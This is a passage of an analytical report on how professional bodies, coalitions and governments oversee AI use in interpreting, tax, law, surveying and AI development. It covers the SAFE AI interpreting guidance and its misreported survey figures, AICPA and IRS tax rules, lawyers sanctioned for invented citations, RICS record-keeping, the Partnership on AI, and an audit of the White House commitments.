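In the slide's text, the second step is to use AI, but both AI outcomes in the accompanying flowchart are labeled "Use AI with Human Oversight". A hospital following the text could therefore leave simple calls to the machine, even though the flowchart would require a person to be involved in all of them.

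The procedure also requires a check of the AI's capability only when the content is complex. A simple appointment reminder in an Indigenous language would go to the AI even if the system handles that language poorly. Allen herself warned that a tool might be an "80% solution" in one language and a 30% solution in another. Checking capability first would fix this.

The task force and CoSET went into more detail in their *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, Part A of which came out on 27 August 2025. The SAFE AI Task Force (2025) describes five checklists, which cover an organisation's readiness, the needs of particular settings such as courts and schools, the risk of each use, the vendor, and the wording of requests for bids. The last includes template language requiring a pilot and a human backup.

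In the risk checklist, organisations rate each use on a five-point scale from "no risk" to "high risk", with examples to guide them. Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* deliberately leaves the definitions of low and high risk to each organisation, because circumstances differ. The drawback is that a hospital under pressure to save money can rate its own discharge instructions as low risk.

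CoSET doesn't think a single scale is enough, so its risk framework looks at the technology, the people communicating and the type of interaction. Ordering lunch is usually harmless, for example, but a mistranslation could kill a customer with a peanut allergy. Jeff Shaul said precautions should rise with the risk, from asking for consent, to adding a human interpreter, to dropping the AI altogether. CoSET was due to present the framework at a summit on sign language and AI in April 2026, according to MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*.

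A hypothetical phone call shows how the steps and the framework work together. A Spanish speaker calls a heart clinic whose AI interpreter did well on Spanish calls in a pilot. She speaks clearly and the line is good, so neither the technology nor the caller raises special concern.

| What she says | Low risk? | Simple? | Is the AI capable? | Who interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to move her appointment to Thursday | Yes | Yes | Not asked | AI |
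| She complains at length about a rude receptionist | Yes | No | Yes, according to the pilot | AI with human oversight |
| She mentions that her chest tightens on the stairs | No | Not asked | Not asked | A qualified human |

The third row is the hardest to put into practice, because someone has to notice that the call has changed. If the AI translates "tightens" as "feels a bit uncomfortable", the receptionist may see no reason to transfer the caller. The clinic could reduce this danger by bringing in an interpreter at any mention of the body or medicine. It could also tell callers, in their own language, how to ask for one.

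With the mixed service in the second row, an interpreter who listens live can catch errors in time, but the clinic still has to pay for one. Checking recordings afterwards is cheaper and may improve later calls, but it comes too late to help the caller who was recorded.

### Parts B and C

Part B should set out technical specifications, including performance measures and the minimum to expect from an AI model. Part C should turn the law into purchasing criteria and daily procedures. Shaul said in the podcast that Part B would arrive "in the fall". The episode came out in March 2026, but the speakers must have recorded it in August 2025, because Allen said in it that Part A had launched that month. Shaul must therefore have meant autumn 2025. MultiLingual's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, which accompanied the episode, lists both parts as "expected later this year".

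Neither part appears to have come out by early December 2026. The delay matters most for judging whether an AI is capable, which Part B was supposed to help buyers do. In the meantime, buyers have a September 2024 report on evaluation criteria, which CSA Research wrote for the task force, and whatever they learn from their own pilots. Large hospitals can run a good pilot in Spanish, but few have enough staff who speak languages such as Somali or Mam to judge the results in all the languages they need.

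### What the survey found, and a wrong figure

CSA Research also ran the perception survey behind the guidance, with one version for people who use interpreters and another for everyone else in the market. The founders raised the money, so one founder's employer did research that the other founders helped fund.

The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) summarised the results in slides for a group of federal language specialists. The survey had 2,543 respondents in 82 countries; 79% were in the United States and 67% were interpreters. Only 11% had used or tested automated interpreting to more than a slight extent.

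| Statement or question | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't right to replace people with machines for interpreting | 2,256 respondents | 74% agreed |
| A machine is better than no interpreter | 2,256 respondents | 44% agreed |
| Is AI suitable for low-risk conversations? | 243 end users | 54% said mostly or totally |
| Is AI suitable for high-risk conversations? | 243 end users | 16% said mostly or totally |
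| I want to know if a person or a machine is interpreting | 250 end users | 89% agreed |
| If I had to pay, I might choose a machine | 250 end users | 39% agreed |
| If someone else paid, I might choose a person | 250 end users | 76% agreed |

CSA Research weighted the answers by type of respondent, which should keep the interpreters from dominating the results. But weighting can't correct for who chose to take part, and Boostlingo was among the companies urging readers to do so. *Automated Interpreting* (Pielmeier, 2024) describes the "end users" as service recipients and frontline professionals, so some were presumably nurses or social workers rather than patients. The answers also date from late 2023 and early 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so they are better evidence of what people want to be told than of how well current systems work.

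One result changed when the task force presented it in Colorado. Its October 2024 slides have "only 8%" agreeing that a machine is better than no interpreter, compared with 44% in the May slides. Both sets describe the same survey, with the same 2,543 respondents, 82 countries and 3,400 written comments. In May the task force had split the answer into 8% who strongly agreed and 36% who agreed. The correct total is

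8% + 36% = 44%,

and the Colorado slide left out everyone who merely agreed. LanguageLine's *Groundbreaking Study Reveals Combination of Acceptance, Skepticism About AI and Interpretation* supports the higher figure, since it describes opinion on this question as almost evenly split.

The same Colorado slide has two similar mistakes. It gives 9% as the share of respondents who would prefer a machine if they had to pay, but that again counts only those who strongly agreed. It also gives more than 90% as the share who don't trust interpreting apps, but the question was whether they "fully" trusted them.

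All three mistakes make the public look more hostile to machines than it was, which suits interpreters. They probably come from careless summarising, because the same presentation reports that 54% found AI suitable for low-risk conversations. But they still matter, because the audience was a board that advises Colorado's legislature on language access, and a small public body with no interpreter available has to decide whether a machine is better than nothing.

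Even the correct figure needs to be read with care. A machine may well be better than no interpreter at three in the morning in a rural clinic. But if a hospital could have booked an interpreter and didn't, it chose to go without one, and the AI makes that choice easier to defend.

### What American law already requires

Some legal duties resemble the task force's advice but did not come from it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in healthcare. A federal rule under it, published on 6 May 2024, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

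The rule places an enforceable duty on the healthcare organisation. An auditor could check compliance by pulling twenty machine-translated consent forms and asking who reviewed each one and with what qualifications. The rule came out seven weeks before the task force's guidance, so the guidance can't have led to it.

The review clause covers written text. In a spoken consultation, no one can review the interpretation before the patient hears it, so the relevant test is broader. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act has long required organisations that receive federal money to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. Allen suggests applying the same test to AI tools in each language. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires effective communication with Deaf people. Glass argues that the people communicating, not a purchasing department, must judge what is effective.

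ASTM F2575-23, an industry standard for translation, also predates the task force. Since January 2023, it has given translation companies two labels, one for unedited machine translation and one for translation that a bilingual person has reviewed.

Enforcement has weakened since the guidance came out. CLAC (2026), a language-access group in Colorado, has issued statements on Executive Order 14224, which targets language access, and on a Justice Department memorandum directing federal agencies to reduce multilingual services. Allen said that the administration had gone after agencies' ability to check compliance but that the laws themselves "are unchanged". Part A of the toolkit therefore advises organisations to weigh today's budget savings against the cost of rebuilding their services if priorities shift again. That advice is sensible, but a hospital that expects no inspection for several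 years has less reason to follow it.

### Where the advice has had an effect

Vendors have taken up the task force's work most visibly. Certified Languages International's *What Are SAFE AI Interpreting Guidelines?* describes the company as "aligned" with the guidance, on a page that also advertises its human interpreters. Boostlingo's *Guide to AI Interpreting Implementation* offers checklists, escalation procedures and sample scripts, and MasterWord's *How to Evaluate AI Solutions for Meaningful Language Access* has a worksheet for judging possible uses. Boostlingo and MasterWord both employ founders of the task force, so their guides show that the founders' ideas are reaching customers, but not that independent organisations have adopted them. The guides may still help a clinic that would otherwise have had no procedure.

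Some new products fit the mixed model. *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the healthcare interpreting company Equiti bought Lexi AI in October 2026 to combine AI with a network of human interpreters in more than 250 languages. The task force recommends this combination, but it is also an obvious strategy for a company that already has the interpreters.

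Hospitals may be moving faster than the guidance. In May 2024 Pielmeier had not found an organisation that had approved AI as the main interpreter for critical conversations in healthcare or law. Two years later Monash Health, an Australian hospital network where 45% of patients speak another language at home, was testing live AI translation in 10 languages. The trial covers consultations and inpatient care, according to *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026). Some of those conversations would surely fail the task force's first step, though a trial with interpreters on hand could still be a responsible way to learn what the tool can do.

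No hospital policy, purchasing rule or law is known to credit the task force. Lopez Vera concludes, much as the guidance does, that AI should only supplement interpreters and work under supervision, but does not cite the task force. The Council of Europe included AI in its 2026 guidelines on court interpreting, naming sources that include an EU directive, academic research and ISO standards. Interpreters can earn continuing education credit for CoSET's workshop on the risk framework, and the workshop may in time affect how they advise their clients.

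Colorado is the most likely place to find an effect on public policy. After the task force and CoSET addressed the advisory board, the state passed a law ordering an assessment of its language services. Colorado General Assembly's *HB25 1153* requires a report by 31 December 2026 with recommendations on, among other things, evaluating AI as a way to increase access. CLAC says it led the bill, so the task force can't claim much credit for the law. But whoever writes the report will need a way to decide which conversations a machine may handle, and if they use the task force's survey, they should take the figures from the May slides.

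## Tax, law and surveying: voluntary guidance beside enforceable duties

Accountants, lawyers and chartered surveyors are already accountable for their work. An American accountant who files a careless tax return can lose a professional membership, a state licence or the right to represent clients before the tax authority, whether or not software prepared it. A voluntary coalition in such a field has to add something to rules that carry penalties.

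### The Council on AI Risk in Tax

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for certified public accountants, launched the Council on AI Risk in Tax with Danny Werfel on 22 September 2026 (O'Bannon, *AICPA, Former IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel Launch Council on AI Tax Risk*, 2026). Werfel led the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, from March 2023 to January 2025.

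The council's members come from accounting, law, universities, technology and government. *AICPA partners with former IRS commissioner to address AI tax risks* (Umesh, 2026) names three: the National Association of Enrolled Agents, which represents tax specialists licensed by the IRS; the Federation of Tax Administrators, which represents state tax agencies; and San Jose State University. None of the three sells tax software, so it isn't clear which vendors have joined.

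The council's main task is to improve a risk framework that Werfel published in June 2026. It will also look for other guidance and tools that tax firms need, and give members a place to compare what has worked. It plans to meet throughout the year and set best-practice standards.

The council has no record to judge yet. By early December, ten weeks after the launch, The Tax Adviser, the AICPA's tax magazine, had listed the launch among its news but nothing the council had produced since. That is a short time for a committee, and the framework gives it plenty to work on.

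### What the framework contains

*A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, in The Tax Adviser, sets out Werfel's lists of 20 risks for tax authorities and 15 for people who prepare returns. The preparers' risks form five layers, because an uncaught error in one layer causes problems in the next. The invented example in the right-hand column follows one bad deduction up through the layers.

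| Layer | One of its risks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Hallucinated advice | The AI tool suggests a deduction that the law doesn't allow |
| Practice | Failure of professional judgment | A junior accountant accepts it without looking up the rule |
| Legal and regulatory | Malpractice exposure | The firm files the return, and the client later owes tax and a penalty |
| Business | Client trust erosion | The client finds out that AI drafted the return |
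| Workforce and strategic | Skill erosion | The junior never learns the rule and will miss the next error too |

Werfel advises firms to spend the most on the two lowest layers, because stopping an error there costs less than dealing with an angry client and the IRS.

Another risk in the practice layer, "control dilution", is easy to overlook because the firm's rules don't change. Suppose that a partner has 40 hours a week to review returns and the staff produce 80. Each return gets

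40 × 60 / 80 = 30 minutes.

If AI lets the same staff produce 240 returns, the partner has ten minutes to review each one. The partner still signs every return, and the firm still promises a partner's review in its written policy.

Werfel wants firms to begin by defining what a tool may do. A tool that only summarises clients' documents can do less damage than one that drafts positions for a tax return. A firm might allow only summaries at first, and permit drafting after it has tested its checks. It should also ask the vendor a list of questions before signing a contract.

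The list for tax authorities includes problems that accountants don't have. In one scenario in the appendices to *A Risk Framework for the Use of AI in Tax Administration* (Werfel, 2026), an official chatbot wrongly tells a taxpayer that she qualifies for a tax credit. She claims it and receives a penalty notice six months later. Some remedies also conflict. If an authority explains how its software picks returns for audit, honest taxpayers can challenge an unfair choice, but cheats can learn how to avoid an audit.

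This framework is more practical than most of the coalition texts so far, and a firm that doesn't know where to start could use it right away. But the firm rates its own risks, chooses its own controls, and faces no penalty for ignoring the framework entirely. Under the main article, authorities verify a chatbot's accuracy before giving it harder questions, but the article sets no accuracy threshold.

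### What happens to an adviser who files an unread return

The AICPA added AI to its binding rules almost three years before it launched the council, whereas South Africa's public relations institute changed its code only after the Venice Pledge. The AICPA's revised tax standards took effect on 1 January 2024. Its *Statements on Standards for Tax Services No. 1–4* (2026) describes them as "enforceable tax practice standards for members". Many state licensing boards have adopted them, according to TXCPA's *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice* (2026), so a breach can also put an accountant's licence at risk.

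Section 1.4 of the standards covers reliance on tools, including artificial intelligence. Members may reasonably rely on a tool if they use professional judgement and care, and they remain responsible for the result. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* applies this to a member who asks a general chatbot about a client's business tax. Passing on the answer without review would not be reasonable, because the member would be replacing their own judgement with the chatbot's output. The member should check the reasoning, confirm that the sources exist and see whether the law fits the client's facts. Ordinary spreadsheet calculations need much less checking.

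The standards also let members delegate work, but members remain responsible for it. In one case from The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools*, a firm sends data entry and the first draft of a return to an outside company. The firm meets the standard because it investigated the company beforehand and reviews the finished return itself.

An adviser who lets an AI tool draft a client's return and files it unread fails the standard on tools and probably breaks another one. Members generally may not prepare a federal return that takes a position on the client's tax unless they believe in good faith that the position has a realistic possibility of surviving a challenge, and an adviser who hasn't read the return can hardly have formed that belief.

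The IRS's Circular 230 sets rules for accountants, lawyers and enrolled agents who practise before the agency. On 24 June 2026 the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility explained how those rules apply to AI. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes the office's instruction that practitioners "must thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before sending them to a client or the IRS. The office can discipline practitioners who fail to do this.

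| Text | Does filing the unread return break it? | Who can act | Most serious professional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werfel's framework | It goes against the advice | Nobody | None |
| AICPA tax standards | Yes | The AICPA, and state boards that adopted the standards | Expulsion, or loss of the licence |
| Circular 230 | Yes, if the adviser is covered | The IRS | Loss of the right to practise before the IRS |

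### Gaps in the binding rules

The binding rules are easy to apply when an adviser has not read a return, but harder to apply when the adviser spent four minutes on it. Stromsem (2024), in *How to Comply with the New SSTSs*, points out that the AICPA's newer standards set no bright lines and rely on flexible terms such as "reasonable efforts". Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether four minutes was reasonable for a simple return. The flexibility is deliberate, because no fixed number of minutes would suit both a student's return and a multinational's. But it can leave members unsure how to comply with a rule that carries a penalty.

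Circular 230 has a different gap in that it doesn't address reliance on tools, according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethics and use of generative AI systems*. Its 2014 wording lets practitioners rely on other people's work if they take reasonable care in hiring, supervising, training and evaluating them. These conditions suit a junior colleague better than a chatbot. The June guidance addresses this by requiring a review, but the IRS Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, has since asked the IRS to revisit it because the underlying standards predate today's tools.

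The IRS can generally punish a breach of the diligence rule only if the breach was wilful. An adviser who skimmed a return might be able to claim that the breach was accidental, but one who knew that nobody had read it would struggle to do so. The partners who run a firm must take reasonable steps to put adequate procedures in place, but they face discipline only for wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence. In the June guidance, the IRS office expects those procedures to cover training, data handling, accuracy checks and the vetting of AI tools, and expects firms to keep documents showing that they do.

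Many people who prepare tax returns aren't covered by these rules. In most states, anyone with an identification number from the IRS can prepare returns for money, and the IRS's *Drawing the Line* distinguishes "practitioners", who are subject to Circular 230, from others with a more limited role. Unlicensed preparers can be fined under tax law, but neither they nor companies whose software completes the whole return have a licence that could be revoked. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* warns that if such a service makes a mistake, the business owner faces the audit and the fine. Strict rules for accountants alone could send some clients to these cheaper services.

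Finally, somebody has to notice the error. The IRS audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns, and an invented deduction looks much like a real one on the form. The June guidance drew most of its examples of punishment from lawyers in court. It also mentioned Deloitte Australia, which refunded part of its fee after a report for the Australian government turned out to contain invented quotations and sources, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. The government had published that report, so anyone could check its sources, but tax returns are confidential.

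### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers' errors are easier to catch. A lawyer who cites an earlier case in a court filing gives its name and where to find it. The other side has every reason to look it up, and the judge may too. If the case doesn't exist, the judge can say so in a public ruling.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief with cases invented by ChatGPT and stood by them after the court questioned them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made the lawyers write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The judge didn't need an AI rule to do this, because American lawyers who sign a federal court filing already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it.

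In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must protect clients' information, supervise how their staff use AI, charge reasonable fees, correct false statements they have made to a court, and understand the tools well enough to use them competently. The opinion is advisory, and the ABA cannot take away anyone's licence. The binding rules come from the states, most of which base theirs on the ABA's model. Several state bars have also issued opinions that apply existing duties to AI, according to the National Law Review.

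Under the ABA's opinion, how much lawyers must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract in the full set. Each citation in a brief does need to be checked, because a single invented case can mislead the court. This guidance is clearer than a general promise of human oversight, which doesn't specify when checking a sample is enough.

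Courts have penalised many lawyers since *Mata*. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a Texas case from November 2024, the judge fined a lawyer $2,000 for a brief with nonexistent cases and quotations and ordered him to take a course on generative AI. The AICPA's magazine cites the case as a warning to accountants. The IRS guidance lists other penalties that courts have used, including public censure, removal from the case, referral to the state bar and judgment against the party responsible, a penalty that can hurt a client who did nothing wrong.

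### Why a rising count isn't a failure rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It collects decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025, when Charlotin was adding several a day.

A growing list means that penalties haven't ended the practice, but it doesn't mean that lawyers are becoming more careless. More filings are now written with AI, and courts and opposing lawyers know what to look for. The hypothetical figures below show how the count could rise even as lawyers improve.

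| Invented example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Of these, filings with an invented citation | 200 | 400 |
| Share of those that a court identifies | 25% | 50% |
| Cases added to the database | 50 | 200 |
| True failure rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The database grows four times as fast in the second year, even though the failure rate halves. With other figures, the failure rate could rise while the count fell, for instance if judges grew tired of writing rulings about fake citations and stopped.

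The list also mixes lawyers with people who represent themselves, who account for many of the cases. People in this second group have no licence and may never have heard of the ABA, so their mistakes are weak evidence of whether lawyers' professional duties work. Using the database to judge those duties requires counting lawyers separately.

To measure how often lawyers cite nonexistent cases, researchers could draw a random sample of filings each year and look up every citation. Software could do most of this by searching legal databases, but people would still have to check whether the real cases support what the lawyers said about them. Sampling filings from before 2023 as well would show how often lawyers cited nonexistent cases before they had chatbots. Researchers could also compare courts that punish invented citations heavily with courts that mostly give warnings, which would be the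 best test of whether the penalties deter lawyers.

### The surveyors' written records

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further than the AICPA or the ABA in specifying what its members must record. Surveyors value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs, and lenders and buyers rely on their reports. RICS published *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* in September 2025, and it became binding on members and RICS-regulated firms worldwide on 9 March 2026.

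The standard applies where AI has a material impact on a surveying service. A firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails can largely ignore it, while a firm that uses AI to estimate a house's value can't. For work within its scope, surveyors have to produce several records:

- an assessment, before they use a system, of whether AI is the right tool for the task
- a register of the AI systems in use
- a risk register, which the firm reviews at least every quarter
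- notice to the client, in advance, of when and for what purpose the firm will use AI
- a decision on whether the AI's output is reliable enough for its purpose, with the reasons

The last record is the most useful for human control because it is hard to write without looking at what the software examined. Suppose software examines drone photographs of a roof and reports no damage. Under the standard, a surveyor has to consider that result with professional scepticism and record the assumptions behind it and any concerns. The surveyor might write that wet leaves covered the north side in the photographs, that the software can't detect damage beneath them, and that someone needs to inspect that side in person.

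It is easier to paste "output reviewed and considered reliable" into every file than to write a separate note for each decision. An inspector could check for this by comparing the wording of fifty decisions from one firm. Fifty identical notes would justify some questions, though they wouldn't prove that nobody reviewed the output.

Under the standard, the choice between close review and sampling depends on the type of work. Firms can check random samples when a system produces a great many results automatically, as in bulk valuations. A client can ask the firm to explain how it dealt with the risks.

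RICS can investigate members and firms and impose penalties up to fines and expulsion. It doesn't inspect every AI-assisted survey, so it depends on complaints, firms' own reports and its reviews of selected firms. The advance notice to clients should help, because a house buyer who knows that AI assessed the roof may ask questions if the roof later leaks.

No disciplinary decision under the standard is known yet. Nine months is little time for a complaint to arise, be investigated and reach a hearing, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that surveyors are complying or that RICS is lax. RICS could provide an earlier sign of compliance by reporting how many of the firms it reviewed had a complete register.

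### What penalties add

Penalties influence people who would never read voluntary guidance. They also help conscientious staff resist pressure from managers. An accountant whose manager wants them to sign a tax return they haven't read can reply that signing would put their licence at risk, whereas a press officer under similar pressure who has accepted the Venice Pledge can cite only a promise that their employer did not make.

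Enforcement also shows what general rules require in practice. The duty of "reasonable inquiry" gave lawyers little guidance on chatbots in 2022. After *Mata* and the rulings that followed, no lawyer can plausibly argue that asking the chatbot whether its cases are real is enough. The AICPA's standard on tools lacks comparable published cases, so accountants rely on hypothetical examples in the profession's magazine. Publishing anonymised decisions would help them more than another statement that AI can't replace professional judgement.

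The cases from law also show that penalties alone don't stop lawyers from filing invented citations. The duty to check is old, the penalties are public, and each citation takes a few minutes to look up. Some lawyers still don't check because they are in a hurry, and others trust the tool too much because of automation bias. Software that checks every citation before filing may help them more than further penalties would.

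### Where a voluntary council can still help

The tax council could supply the detail that the binding standards leave out, which small firms in particular need. The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* acknowledges that these firms may lack the resources to evaluate a tool extensively, and suggests questions they can ask, such as whether the tool can answer "results not found" instead of making something up.

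Asking questions won't reveal how often a tool makes mistakes, and a small firm can't easily find out alone. Suppose that a tool misreads one tax form in a hundred. If a firm tests it on 50 forms, the chance of seeing no errors at all is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61,

or 61%, so the firm would probably conclude that the tool is perfect. If six such firms pooled their tests, they would have 300 forms, and the chance of missing the problem would fall to

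0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A council could organise this at little cost, as long as the firms removed clients' personal details first. It could also state how many forms a firm should test a tool on before using it for real returns.

A voluntary group can also act faster. The AICPA's standard on tools took effect more than seven months after its adoption, and parts of Circular 230 date from 2014. If an update makes a popular tool misapply a new deduction in February, accountants need to know before the April filing deadline. The council could warn them within days, although it hasn't announced a system for doing so.

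The council's membership may turn out to be its greatest advantage. The AICPA can't discipline a software company or a tax authority, and RICS reaches vendors only through their customers, by requiring surveyors to ask vendors for information and consider the risk if a vendor refuses. A vendor would find it harder to ignore a council that included the big accounting firms and state tax agencies than one small firm.

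Officials also need to be there because, as Werfel points out, a vendor may sell the same product to preparers and to tax authorities. If the product applies a rule incorrectly, it could put an error into a return and then fail to flag it when the authority screens that return. Preparers and the authority would find the error only by comparing their tests, which a professional body can't order a tax authority to do.

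The AICPA's leading role could limit what the council is willing to discuss. In its June guidance, the IRS said that firms should pass savings from AI on to clients. In September the AICPA asked for clarification because the wording seemed to rule out charging by the value of the advice and did not account for the cost of introducing the technology, according to WICPA's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees* (2026). The concern about cost is fair, since careful review takes paid hours. But clients might reasonably want to know how much of the saving is spent on review and how much the firm keeps, and a council led by the accountants' association may be slow to raise the question.

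The council could start with a less contentious step. Werfel's framework already includes questions for vendors. The council could send these questions to the makers of the most widely used tax tools and publish the answers, along with the names of any companies that declined to reply.

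## AI companies: the Partnership on AI, the White House commitments and the Pro-Human Declaration

A doctor can reject an AI tool's advice but can't see how the developer tested the tool or stop them from changing it. The professional bodies can't discipline developers either. A coalition that wants better tools can admit AI companies as members, ask them to sign commitments, or keep them out and campaign for laws that bind them.

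| Approach | Main example | What the companies accept | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies as members | Partnership on AI (2016) | Eight broad tenets | Nobody so far; a yearly independent report is planned | None in the tenets |
| Companies as signatories | White House commitments (2023) | Eight commitments on safety, security and trust | Nobody officially; academics scored them later | None |
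| Companies kept out | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Nothing, unless a legislature acts | Independent overseers, if a law creates them | Liability and some criminal penalties, if a law creates them |

### Companies as members: the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

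Members of the Partnership on AI "believe in and endeavor to uphold" its eight *Tenets*. They will try to make AI benefit as many people as possible, listen to the public, support open research, and work to protect privacy and security. None of the tenets commits members to keeping humans in control. The closest is the seventh, that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate. An accountant who could see why a tool suggested a deduction would be more likely to catch a mistake, but the tenet doesn't oblige any company to provide that explanation.

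The Partnership on AI's firmest promise is to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Facial recognition tested that promise. The Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans on it. The Partnership published an educational resource about facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

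Access Now, an international digital rights group, had joined in about 2019. In Access Now's *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warned that ethical principles needed binding safeguards as well. It resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons:

- Civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership.
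- The Partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.
- Members disagreed so much that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group that wanted outright bans on some technologies.

The disagreement over bans was predictable, because an organisation that seeks consensus between the sellers of a product and the people trying to ban it will rarely endorse a ban. The complaint about companies' attitudes is more serious, because influencing companies is the main reason to admit them. Access Now gave no examples in its letter, but it had spent a year in the Partnership.

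Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes, a smaller step than changing a product. She also believed that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders couldn't check this.

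Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a stand would have the most impact. It had taken a firm position against using algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but they did so during mass protests over racial justice, and Lyons didn't count the suspensions among the Partnership's results.

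### What the Partnership does now

The Partnership has grown to more than 150 organisations in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). It publishes reports on subjects such as AI agents and runs a committee on responsible AI for companies that use the technology. The Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* still lists the ACLU as a partner, but not Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or Human Rights Watch, which were all members in 2020. Those three may have left for reasons other than Access Now's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, isn't listed either, so the Partnership can't influence it through membership.

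In July 2026 the Partnership on AI announced two projects to measure progress (Partnership on AI, 2026). One is a public website, the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will report their actions, progress and outcomes. The other is a yearly independent report on whether those actions produce results. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said in the release that the field "does not lack principles" and that "what it lacks is proof". Access Now had made a similar point six years earlier.

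The hub's categories are close to adoption, implementation and outcome, which is promising. But organisations will write their own entries, and those with nothing to report don't have to submit one. The yearly report could correct for this if its writers are free to criticise the Partnership's funders, who include companies. In 2025 the board's chair was a director of AI research at Apple, and a Google DeepMind employee joined the board. A good early sign would be a report that names a large member and a promise it didn't keep.

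### Companies as signatories: the White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Healthcare organisations made a separate pledge in December 2023. The AI companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

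The eight commitments cover how companies build and release AI models. None requires a professional to review what a model produces, but several could help professionals who do. For example, the companies promised to publish what their models do badly and which uses they advise against, and a hospital needs to know both when choosing a tool.

In July the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under either version, a company could keep its commitments without doing anything about the products that lawyers and journalists were already using.

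The White House also set up no way to monitor the companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the first comprehensive check. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies, which meant making

30 × 16 = 480 decisions.

The researchers used as evidence only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They searched by hand, then used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. For each indicator, a company got one point if its documents showed it had done what was required, and zero if they didn't or if the researchers found nothing.

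Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. One indicator, for example, is whether a company takes steps to "protect children".

| Commitment | Points available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
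| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges, and educate people about it | 3 | 35% |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |

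The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%.

### How Apple got 13.3%

Apple earned four points. It had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and it had reported its models' capabilities, published research on AI safety, and worked on privacy. Its score was therefore

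4 / 30 ≈ 13.3%.

Some of the missing points were close calls. Apple had described attacking its own models to find weaknesses, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because its technical report didn't specify which risks it had looked for. It also got no point for publishing some safety results, including how its models responded to hostile prompts. Wang and colleagues probably withheld that point for the same reason they withheld it from Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, whose published tests left out the most severe risks, such as help with making weapons. With both points Apple would have had 6 out of 30, or 20%, and would still have come last. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the other companies had signed more than 15 months before it.

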